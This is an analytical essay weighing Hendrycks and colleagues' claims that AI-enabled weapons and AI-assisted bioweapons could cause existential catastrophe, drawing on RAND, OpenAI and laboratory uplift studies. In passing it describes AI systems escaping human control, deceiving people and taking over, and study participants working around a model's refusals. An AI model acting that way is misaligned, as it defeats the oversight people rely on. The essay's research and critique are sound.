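# How Dangerous Are AI-Enabled Weapons? The Debate over Dan Hendrycks and Colleagues' Claims

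## What Hendrycks and colleagues claim about AI and weapons

The term weaponization covers two uses of artificial intelligence. A military can build AI into a weapon or its chain of command, so that software flies the aircraft, selects the target or recommends the strike. Someone can also use AI to design, make or deliver a weapon that contains no AI, such as a pathogen or a toxic chemical. The dispute is over whether a disaster caused by AI-enabled weapons could be one from which humanity never recovers, or would kill a great many people and then end.

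Since 2022, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and various co-authors have argued that weaponization is one of the ways AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe. According to AI Frontiers' *Dan Hendrycks*, he founded and directs the Center for AI Safety and is editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers, which the center funds. Critics reply that the claim is speculative, that AI has so far given attackers little measurable help, or that Hendrycks is presenting a catastrophe as an existential threat.

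### Hazards, risks and the ability to cope

The vocabulary comes from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), which borrowed much of it from safety engineering for chemical plants and similar systems. A hazard is a source of potential harm. An existential risk is one that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the plainest example, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) adds permanent dystopia. A catastrophic risk, in the sense relevant to this debate, is a risk of very large harm from which humanity could still recover. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* discusses both kinds of risk under the heading of catastrophe, so readers have to work out which kind each passage means.

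Hendrycks and Mazeika break a risk down with a "notional" equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hazard means how severe and how common the danger is. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. The multiplication sign means only that the terms interact. A plant's owner can lower the risk from chemical leaks by switching to less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building far from towns (exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (vulnerability). For an engineered disease, hazard would be roughly how deadly the pathogen is, exposure how many people it reaches, and vulnerability their lack of immunity. AI that helps someone make a worse pathogen, or helps more people make one, increases the hazard.

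A second version adds what happens afterwards:

Risk = (Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability) / Ability to Cope

Hendrycks and colleagues note that the ability to cope may be zero if people lose control of a strong AI system. They add that existential catastrophes are permanent by definition, so the equation, which divides by the ability to cope, makes their risk unlimited. This result follows from the meaning of "existential", and the equation cannot show that a particular weapon poses an existential risk. The equation also leaves out probability, which the authors include separately by weighting each hazard by its chance of occurring. Someone who thinks societies would eventually contain an engineered pandemic, however great the harm, would assign a positive value to the ability to cope and get a very large but finite risk. Much of the disagreement over whether the risks are catastrophic or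 existential is about people's ability to cope.

Permanence is also why they worry about events that may be unlikely. They measure reliability in nines. A process that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. The remaining risk of ordinary failures becomes acceptable at some point, but humanity could not recover from even one existential catastrophe. If existential catastrophes occur at random at a constant rate, each extra nine cuts the probability of one tenfold and makes civilization last ten times as long on average.

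### Weapons with AI in them, and weapons made with its help

In an appendix, Hendrycks and Mazeika describe eight "speculative hazards and failure modes". Weaponization comes first, and the others include deception by AI systems and human dependence on machines. The two-paragraph entry on weaponization combines two arguments that require different evidence.

Some of the claims Hendrycks and colleagues make concern AI inside weapons. They observe that learning algorithms can outperform humans at aerial combat and that researchers have been developing AI for automated cyberattacks. They also note that military leaders have discussed giving AI decisive control over nuclear silos, and that superpowers have declined to sign agreements banning autonomous weapons. They fear that an accident in an automated retaliation system could escalate into a major war. They expect countries to find it hard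 to hold back, because the one with the most intelligent AI could gain a strategic advantage.

In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues developed this argument with specific examples. They cite simulated dogfights in 2020 in which an AI agent beat a human fighter pilot five to nil, and a drone that probably attacked retreating forces in Libya that year without human oversight. They also describe the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another erased a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes, and imagine a "flash war" in which automated defenses exchange strikes too fast for anyone to intervene. The market recovered quickly, but recovery might not be possible in a war. They suggest that an AI could have started a nuclear war in the place of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and ignored it. They argue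 that competition adds to the danger, because leaders who expect a 99% chance of losing a war without some dangerous technology may accept a 10% chance of human extinction with it. Those percentages are illustrative, and the argument as a whole relies on analogies and near misses. Most of the destruction it describes would come from existing nuclear arsenals, with AI as a new way of setting them off.

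The other strand concerns people who use AI to make weapons. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that "rogue actors" could still cause significant harm even if researchers learned to make AI systems do what their makers intend and every superpower renounced destructive AI. As with nuclear and biological weapons, they argue, one irrational or malevolent actor is enough to cause massive harm. In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues extended the argument to reckless actors, pointing out that if many research groups have a dangerous model, any one of them can release it if it thinks the risk is worth taking, even if all the others disagree.

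Their standard example of a malevolent actor is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released a chemical weapon in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They describe its motive as bringing about the end of the world. The case is good evidence that groups with unlimited aims exist, but also that such a group can fall far short of them. Hendrycks thinks AI might help such groups close that gap.

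The 2022 entry ends by contrasting a stolen warhead, which is only one weapon, with a powerful AI system, which a thief could steal and spread widely in what "could just be a matter of copy and pasting". The thief would copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that let anyone with suitable hardware run the system. Anyone who has the weights can also try to remove the safeguards, and no developer can recall weights from the public internet.

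Hendrycks and colleagues count each strand toward existential risk even if it would not cause extinction by itself. They call weaponization a possible "on-ramp" to other existential risks, meaning that it could make a later disaster more likely. They say the existence of lethal autonomous weapons is not necessarily a catastrophe, but may lead to one through malicious use, accidents, loss of control or a greater likelihood of war. An army that hands decisions to machines to keep pace with a rival also makes it harder to take back control of those decisions. The on-ramp claim is weaker than "AI weapons could kill everyone", and harder to test, because its truth depends on later hazards.

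### From "speculative" to "existential threat"

Hendrycks and Mazeika hedge their claims throughout the 2022 paper. They call their hazards speculative, introduce weaponization with "some are concerned", and say that existential risk from AI in general is often thought improbable, with some estimates in the single-digit percentages over the next century. They give no separate estimate for weapons.

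A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote about biology with much less of that caution. They write that engineered pandemics from AI-assisted bioweapons "could constitute an existential threat to humanity", reasoning that AI would multiply the number of people able to make a pathogen and that attackers have the advantage over defenders. But the damage they go on to describe is less than existential. They speak of a pandemic that kills millions, perhaps billions, and of "global catastrophe". In their illustrative story, an extremist group that has failed for years for lack of expertise obtains a leaked AI model, which designs a virus and explains how to produce it. The virus spreads unnoticed for months and kills millions of people, and they leave open whether anyone ever contains it. That outcome is appalling, and catastrophic by the definitions above, but they do not describe how humanity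 would then fail to recover.

*AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety's short version for the public, is uneven in the same way. The center warns that AI in command of militaries could escalate conflicts "to an existential scale", while it says engineered pandemics could be far deadlier than any in history.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* for people who make national-security policy. (Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.) They name three threats to states: rival states, terrorists, and AI systems that escape human control. They argue that AI puts attacks once limited to nation-states within reach of small terrorist groups. With AI guidance, they say, a cult like Aum Shinrikyo could do far more harm than it did in 1995, and some AI systems without safeguards already outscore experts on virology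 benchmarks. They also argue that sabotaging power grids and water systems has so far taken highly skilled operatives or a state, but that AI could supply the skill. AI could also make such attacks harder to trace, which in their view raises the danger of escalation between great powers.

The tone is firmer than before, and one heading is "AI Lowers Barriers to Bioterrorism", without a "may". The remedies are firmer too. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced AI chips as they track enriched uranium, and want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist. They think publishing such weights may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing them, because terrorists are more likely than states to build bioweapons.

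In discussing terrorism, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a small release of a self-replicating agent could grow into a "worldwide calamity". Their example closest to a larger threat is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms with reversed molecular structures that might evade immune defenses and that they describe as formidable to create. They raise human extinction when they discuss loss of control. In that scenario, someone deliberately releases an AI, which then uses biological weapons to cripple humanity's ability to respond before it takes over. Biological weapons are only one part of this disaster, which also requires an AI with its own aims and the means to act on them.

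Hendrycks and colleagues softened their position on military AI between 2023 and 2025. In 2023, they presented an AI arms race as a trap and cooperation as the way out. In 2025, they called AI-enabled weapons increasingly essential to military strength and large-scale drone production close to inevitable, though they still warned about flash wars and wanted explicit human approval for attacks more likely to escalate a conflict.

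### The drug-design study

Hendrycks's 2022 and 2023 papers both rely on one experiment for evidence that AI can help to create weapons. Fabio Urbina and three co-authors reported it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. The organizers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons had asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to speak about how someone might misuse AI for drug discovery. In response, the company's scientists set their software to search for toxic molecules, which it normally avoids. In under six hours it generated about 40,000, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic.

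Hendrycks and Mazeika summarize this in their appendix as "AlphaFold has discovered new chemical weapons", which is wrong about both the software and the result. The experiment used the company's own software, MegaSyn, as Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reported, not AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The main text of the same paper correctly refers to "ML-based drug discovery". The team also discovered no weapons, and made no physical molecules, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a notice from the university of one of the co-authors. Urbina and the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, were so uneasy about the list that they chose not to narrow it down further by computer or test anything on it.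 By 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues had corrected the account, referring to "candidate" agents and an AI system for designing drugs.

The error matters less than the difficulty of turning a candidate molecule into a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefense at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programs have repeatedly shown how something possible in theory can fail in practice. Elana Fertig, a quantitative scientist at Johns Hopkins, thought the speed of the search could still make a lethal weapon quicker to develop. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computational drug design, the experiment established how easily such a tool can be redirected but did not prove that its particular outputs were toxic. That reading seems right. The experiment does support the idea that AI built for medicine can be used to cause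 harm. But it was run by professional drug designers using a tool they knew well, so it is little evidence of what novices could do. It also has no bearing on whether anyone could contain an engineered disease, because chemicals do not reproduce.

### What the biological argument needs

Of all the routes from weapons to existential catastrophe in these papers, the biological one depends most directly on AI helping people to make something. Laid out in order, it has four steps:

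1. AI widens access to the skills needed to make a biological weapon, so that people who lack expert training can get them.
2. More people then succeed in making and releasing one. This takes intent, materials and working laboratory practice as well as knowledge.
3. Defenders cannot contain the result. Detection, quarantine, vaccines and treatment all arrive too late or do too little.
4. The harm is beyond recovery: either no one survives, or the survivors can never rebuild what humanity might have become.

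Each step can be true without the next one being true. If only the first is true, more people know how to do something terrible, but nobody manages it. If the first three are true, the result is a pandemic that could be the worst in history, which is roughly where the 2023 story stops. Only the fourth removes any ability to cope and makes the risk existential in the sense that Hendrycks and Mazeika defined. Their papers offer the least argument for this step, and it is the one that no experiment can test directly. Researchers can test the first step by giving some people an AI model and others only the internet, then comparing what they manage to do.

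## Theoretical arguments about attackers, defenders and existential scale

Scholars of international security use the term offense-defense balance for how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on a claim about this balance when they argue that an engineered pandemic could outpace any defense. In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues thought it unclear whether AI would help cyberattacks or cyberdefense more, but wrote that in bioterrorism "the attacker has the advantage".

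### The offense-defense balance

In a founding 1978 article on the balance between offense and defense, the political scientist Robert Jervis examined the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its neighbors feel less safe. He argued that the dilemma gets worse when attacking is easy, because states then have more to fear from one another and more reason to strike first. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, note that Jervis considered both how much a given investment achieves in attack or defense and the advantage of moving first. Most later work, including theirs, deals only with investment.

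Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. They were answering critics who said that the idea had no agreed definition and that nobody could measure it. Because their definition is about taking territory, it suits armies but not a cult that wants to spread a disease.

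Garfinkel and Dafoe offer a more general version. They write F(A, D) for the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D, with success defined by the attacker's goal. They hold the ratio of A to D fixed and examine how F changes as both investments grow. In their simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, this growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

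Suppose, in the cyberattack model, that a program has ten undiscovered flaws and that the attacker and the defender each find *k* of them at random. The attacker can use only the flaws it found that the defender missed, which on average number *k*(1 − *k*/10). This average is 0.9 if each side finds one flaw, 2.5 if each finds five, 0.9 again if each finds nine, and zero if both find all ten. In this model, AI tools that improve both sides' searches equally would therefore favor attackers until each side was finding about half of the flaws, and defenders after that. Defenders would also gain if the tools led both sides to the same flaws.

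In both models, the later shift toward defense happens because the defender can eventually cover every opening. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could ever fill the air around it with enough interceptors, so they expect growth in missile numbers to keep favoring the attacker. They leave pathogens to future work, but the same reasoning applies. A defense that works against one disease at a time can never cover every disease an attacker might choose or design. Clean indoor air and good respirators block many airborne diseases at once, and a society could in principle have enough of them. The model's single round is a bigger limitation for disease than for missiles, because the model cannot represent a vaccine that arrives halfway through a pandemic.

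### The case for attackers in biology

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage because viruses spread exponentially. They write that the omicron variant of the coronavirus had infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. Lockdowns caused a global recession and still could not stop COVID-19 from killing millions. Omicron is good evidence of how fast a virus can spread, but it was much less deadly than the viruses in their scenarios, and people try harder to avoid a disease that kills most of those who catch it.

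Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, compared attackers and defenders more systematically in August 2025. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (Turner, 2025) summarizes the five asymmetries they identified, four of which favor the attacker. Pathogens spread faster than anyone can develop and distribute vaccines. Attacks cost less than defenses. An attacker can pick one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or a variant, while defenders must prepare for all of them. And an attacker can fail and try again, whereas a single failure of defense could be catastrophic. The fifth asymmetry favors defenders, who have more money, better equipment and open access to science, though this advantage could shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper. The claim that attackers can keep trying seems overstated, since a group working in secret risks exposure with every attempt.

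People often illustrate the cost gap between attackers and defenders by comparing about $100,000 to develop a biological weapon with over $1 billion to develop a vaccine. *AI Ramps Up Threat of Low-Cost Biological Weapons*, a news article, attributes both figures to a RAND report on an exercise in which teams of experts played the attackers. The Japan Times (2024) attributes the lower figure to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, who thought that developing a virus that could kill millions might now cost less than $100,000 with AI. Matheny added that a pathogen able to kill hundreds of millions would cost no more to create than one able to kill hundreds of thousands.

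The $100,000 estimate for making a virus can hardly include a laboratory, trained staff and years of failed attempts, so it best fits an attacker who already has them. The offense-defense balance depends on what an attacker must spend to expect a certain degree of success, so dividing the $1 billion cost of a vaccine by $100,000 doesn't measure it. The $100,000 estimate comes with no stated chance that the virus would start a pandemic, whereas a vaccine can protect whole countries, and rich governments can afford $1 billion. The comparison is more telling across many pathogens. At $1 billion each, vaccines against all 1,500 known human pathogens would cost $1.5 trillion, and they might still fail against an engineered variant.

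### The case for defenders

AI can also help people trying to stop outbreaks. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes giving trusted institutions AI models to look for early signs of an outbreak in genetic and clinical data, speed up work on treatments and diagnostic tests, and improve respirators and air cleaning. The document is a plan from a company that sells such models, and it is evidence of what defenders might do with AI rather than what they have achieved.

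Vaccines show both the promise and the limits of using AI for defence. Scientists can already design an mRNA vaccine within hours of learning a pathogen's genetic sequence, according to War on the Rocks. Trials, manufacture and distribution take much longer, and AI can do less to shorten them because, as OpenAI puts it, "biology is physical".

Attackers also need materials, equipment and a working laboratory, and AI supplies none of these. Researchers disagree about how much a lack of hands-on skill would hold them back. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that relying on that barrier gives a false sense of security. Defenders may have to produce far more than attackers, because they need doses for entire populations, while an attacker may need only one working batch of a virus that spreads by itself.

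Defenders have a chance to stop an attacker when the DNA is made. Turning a computer's design into a virus requires DNA, and most people order it from a company that can check the sequence first. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) call DNA synthesis a critical control point, but warn that AI puts it under strain. Screening software has largely looked for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and AI can design quite different sequences that have the same function. Benchtop synthesis machines are another gap, because their owners don't have to order DNA from a company. Chan and colleagues recommend several layers of defense, which seems sensible because each layer has known weaknesses.

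### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think society should put most of its protection at these later steps and relatively little on the AI model itself. They set out this view in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", best known for arguing that AI will change the economy slowly because businesses take time to adopt it. In a follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they concede that slow adoption gives no protection from attackers, who don't need to reorganize a company to do harm. Their argument about misuse relies instead on the offense-defense balance and on resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. For biology, they recommend screening DNA orders better, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to attempt an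 attack with AI so that others can close the gaps they find.

Their first main objection to controlling the models is that it will not work for long. Nuclear non-proliferation depends on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no such bottleneck, and models that anyone can download trail the best ones by months. Their second objection is that restrictions burden developers and honest users, and a government would have to keep extending them to keep them effective. They accept that precaution can be right, but think it needs a stronger justification than responding to demonstrated harm does, especially when less restrictive measures are available.

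Their favorite precedent is software security. Tools that find software flaws far faster than any human have been free for years, and defenders benefited from these tools because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. The precedent is weaker for disease because nobody can fix millions of human immune systems overnight, the way a software company can fix millions of machines.

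Other critics object to the word "normal". The follow-up replies to one of them, the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that AI develops abilities its makers did not foresee, which makes earlier technologies a poor guide. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but says it does not follow that the technology is normal. Both objections to the label are fair, but they do less to weaken the case for screening DNA orders, which would help against attackers whether or not they use AI.

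Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott give a more practical reply in AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), arguing that keeping virology skills from unvetted users allows time to stockpile protective equipment and prepare a response. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a delay can help defenders. They also admit that the American government has a poor record of investing in resilience, which weakens the case for relying on resilience alone. Hendrycks and colleagues had themselves recommended wastewater monitoring and better protective equipment in 2023. The remaining dispute is over how many months of delay a restriction on models can provide, what its drawbacks are, and whether governments would use the time.

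### Does risk rise with the number of skilled people?

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2023 that some 30,000 people had the talent, training and access to technology needed to create new pathogens. They called the chance of an engineered pandemic "proportional" to the number of such people, so if AI increased that number by orders of magnitude, the risk would rise by as much. Two years later, Hendrycks and Hiscott started with "a few hundred virologists" from top programs, imagined chatbots giving hundreds of millions of users the same skills, and again concluded that the probability of a deliberate release would grow by orders of magnitude.

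Going from 300 people to 300 million is a millionfold increase, while starting from 30,000 makes it ten-thousandfold. Neither figure measures the increase in capable attackers, because using a chatbot does not give someone a virologist's skill. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves wrote in April 2025 that no freely available model could make and release a virus for a user with no expertise. They also list the certified facilities, clearances and training that researchers need to handle dangerous pathogens, none of which a chatbot provides.

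Proportionality leaves out the absolute number of attempts, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 30,000 skilled people each have a 1 in 10 million chance of attempting an attack in a given year. The expected number of attempts is 30,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.003 a year, or about one every 330 years. If AI makes the pool a hundred times larger and the newcomers are just as likely to try, the expected number rises to 0.3 a year, or roughly one every three years.

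Attempts have indeed risen a hundredfold. But suppose the newcomers succeed only a tenth as often as the original group. Their 0.297 expected attempts then produce as many successes as 0.0297 attempts by the original group. Adding the original 0.003 gives 0.0327, so successful attacks rise about 11-fold. In general, if the pool grows by a factor of *m* and each newcomer is *r* times as likely as an original member to carry out a successful attack, then

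Increase in successful attacks = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Hendrycks and colleagues' claim corresponds to the case where newcomers succeed as often as existing attackers (*r* = 1). If newcomers succeed only a hundredth as often (*r* = 0.01), a pool of attackers 100 times larger roughly doubles the number of successful attacks.

The value of *r* could also be higher than these examples suggest. It combines skill with intent, and virologists, who chose long training and work under supervision, may be less likely than newcomers to attempt an attack. If newcomers were ten times as likely to try and a tenth as likely to succeed, the differences would cancel out and the hundredfold increase would return. AI might also make the original experts more effective, which the formula ignores. Hendrycks is right that more capable people means more risk, as long as any of them wish to do harm, but the size of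 the increase depends on quantities that nobody has measured well. Even many more attacks would not by themselves make the worst attack more severe.

### From catastrophe to extinction

RAND's "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence", published in May 2025, is the most direct study of the worst case. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of three tried to refute the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

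Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive, because humans are too numerous and too widely scattered. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the usable farmland.

Pathogens came closer to causing extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality. The main obstacle was that the attacker would have to find and kill communities that isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the researchers could not determine whether pathogens were likely to cause extinction, but wrote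 that "we cannot rule out the possibility". Climate was the clearest threat, through the secret manufacture of extremely potent greenhouse gases, though the team could not say what AI would add.

RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running after its human maintainers had died. These requirements are relevant to the 2023 story of extremists with a leaked model. The extremists might start a terrible pandemic, but they would have no obvious way to find and kill the survivors, and many of the extremists would probably die of the disease themselves.

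The RAND team considered how a smaller death toll could still end in extinction. An attacker might combine a pathogen with nuclear strikes on the places where people survived, or the next natural disaster might kill off a much reduced population. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) cite earlier work and consider a collapse from which no civilization ever recovers extremely unlikely. But RAND tested only for extinction, while Hendrycks and colleagues also count permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe.

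The Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group, also argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which it says killed 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI would likewise need to kill only enough people to take control, the group argues, and could kill the rest later. The group admits that this is speculative. The argument supports Hendrycks's idea of weapons as an on-ramp, but it depends mostly on the AI keeping control afterwards.

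The same distinction helps in assessing Hendrycks and Mazeika's risk formula. Setting the ability to cope to zero assumes the conclusion unless someone first shows why no one could cope. There is at least an argument for using zero for an AI that has escaped control, because it could keep blocking every attempt at recovery. That argument does not apply to a virus, which does not plan, and remote communities, natural immunity and protective equipment all give people some ability to cope with one. If every existential risk is assigned a zero, however improbable, the formula also cannot help anyone decide which to work on first.

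The flash war that Hendrycks and colleagues fear depends on governments letting machines retaliate automatically. They see signs that some governments are willing to do so in MonsterMind, an American system for blocking cyberattacks that became public through a leak in 2014, and in suggestions that it might later strike back without human involvement. They add that autonomous weapons would spare leaders the political cost of dead soldiers. Researchers at RAND also see several ways AI could lead to war, but they titled their article on the subject "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't". Governments can also keep people in charge of nuclear launches, so the danger depends heavily on choices they have yet to make. If they chose badly, the war could kill hundreds of millions of people, but Vermeer estimates that it would probably not kill everyone.

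### Preparing before there is proof

Critics accuse Hendrycks and his co-authors of speculating because much of this reasoning concerns events that have never happened. Vermeer's team doubted that extinction forecasts, which often fall between 0 and 10% by 2100, were much use to policymakers. Narayanan and Kapoor made a version of the same complaint when they demanded a stronger justification.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that waiting for proof is itself dangerous. They write that it would have been a mistake to wait for a full understanding of COVID-19 before acting, and that some harms cannot be repaired. They want developers to go slowly enough to bring existential risk down to a negligible level, for example below 0.001% per century. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that safeguards can take months to build, so a company that starts building them only when tests show danger will leave its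 users with a dangerous model until they are ready.

The severity of a possible disaster is a good reason to prepare, though it doesn't make the disaster more likely. If we ignore the downsides of restrictions, this reasoning could justify any of them, because anyone can imagine a disaster that is bad enough. Vermeer, who thinks extinction by AI is "not absurd" but very hard to bring about, rejects a shutdown of AI development because people would lose its benefits. He still recommends better pandemic surveillance and investment in AI safety research. These measures would be worthwhile even if the worst outcome were a pandemic that killed millions, so governments don't need to settle whether AI could cause extinction before funding them. A permanent ban on publishing the weights of capable models has much greater downsides, and the case for it depends more on how much those models help an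 attacker.

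## Controlled experiments on whether AI helps people make biological weapons

Researchers call the improvement in people's performance on a task when they use AI, compared with the internet alone, "uplift." The AI in these experiments is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The stronger studies are randomized controlled trials, which randomly assign who gets the LLM. Participants wrote plans, answered questions or worked with harmless materials, and none of them made a weapon, so part of the dispute is over how far the results apply to a real attack.

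### Two early studies of planning and research

RAND ran one of the first comparisons, using models available in summer 2023. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 main teams of three people play attackers planning a biological attack. They wrote four scenarios, including one about a doomsday cult that wanted a global catastrophe, and assigned three teams to each. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had an LLM, a different one for each team. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member. The suggested mix for each team was a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone used to working with LLMs, so the teams were not novices.

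Eight experts in biology and security scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), once for its biology and once for its operations. A plan's viability was the geometric mean of the two scores (the square root of their product). This penalizes lopsided plans, since scores of 9 and 1 give a viability of 3, while an ordinary average would give 5.

Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with an LLM averaged 3.30. Users of one LLM scored 0.12 points above the internet-only teams, and users of the other scored 0.56 below. The *p*-value for the overall difference of 0.22 points was 0.64, which means that if LLMs had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. The experts did not rate any plan as satisfactory.

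Twelve teams are too few to support a firm conclusion. The reported statistics imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, so a rough 95% range for the effect of LLM access runs from 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Differences between teams mattered more than access to an LLM. Mouton and colleagues added three teams outside the main comparison, all with LLMs. Two of them knew little about biology or LLMs, and their plans came last and third from last of the 15. The third, made up of LLM specialists, came first with 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attribute that score to careful reading of published research, and they note that this plan skipped the group review, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. One of the two LLMs also refused many questions, so the exercise partly measured that model's safeguards.

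OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biology experts, who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Participants worked individually on five research tasks, one for each stage of an attack from the first idea to release. Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which came from LLM users.

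Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. The two gains are hard to compare because the experts had a version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent time trying to get around its refusals. OpenAI reported that neither gain was statistically significant.

That conclusion depends on a correction for multiple comparisons. A researcher who runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has about a 40% chance of getting at least one. The Bonferroni correction that OpenAI used lowers this risk by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of ten tests would have to meet a 0.5% threshold. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been statistically significant without the correction.

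Gary Marcus, a psychologist and professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have applied the correction, because the study tested one obvious question, whether an LLM makes people more accurate, and a single question needs no correction. He also noted that on each of the five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it. If each task were a coin flip, that would happen by luck once in 32 times. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, against one of the 25 without it.

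Marcus is right that the correction makes real effects easier to miss, and OpenAI itself wrote that missing a danger can be far worse than a false alarm. But OpenAI reported five different measures, and choosing accuracy as the main one after seeing the results is what the correction guards against. His other evidence is weaker. The same people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to have slightly better researchers could score higher on every one. And if five high scorers were distributed at random among the 50 experts, four or more would be in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. Still, GPT-4 probably helped experts a little with research.

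Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought both organizations had overstated their conclusions. RAND tested whether people could write a plan and OpenAI tested whether they could find information, but neither tested whether they could make a weapon. The same differences in score might have been statistically significant with many more participants. Walsh also criticized RAND for not naming the LLMs it used, and OpenAI for giving participants who missed an early step no credit for later ones.

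Even a significant gain would have been hard to interpret, because OpenAI could not say how much extra access to information would be dangerous. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes testing for material help toward attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. An AI model could meet that threshold and still be far from helping anyone start a pandemic.

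OpenAI's staff were surprised by how much dangerous information was already online. Yet Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, only 36 of which involved a biological weapon. Those 36 killed an average of 0.25 people each. If the information is easy to find and attacks are still this rare, most would-be attackers must lack something else, such as laboratory skill, materials or the wish to use disease.

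### The Active Site laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested laboratory skill directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their trial, run by the nonprofit Active Site, is the largest so far in a wet lab, where people handle real biological materials. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, most of them undergraduates and half from biological fields. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through tasks that imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or human help.

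The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use LLMs as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The LLM group could choose among the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off. The main measure, registered before the trial began, was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

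Four of the 77 LLM users succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%). LLM users were 0.79 times as likely to succeed (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

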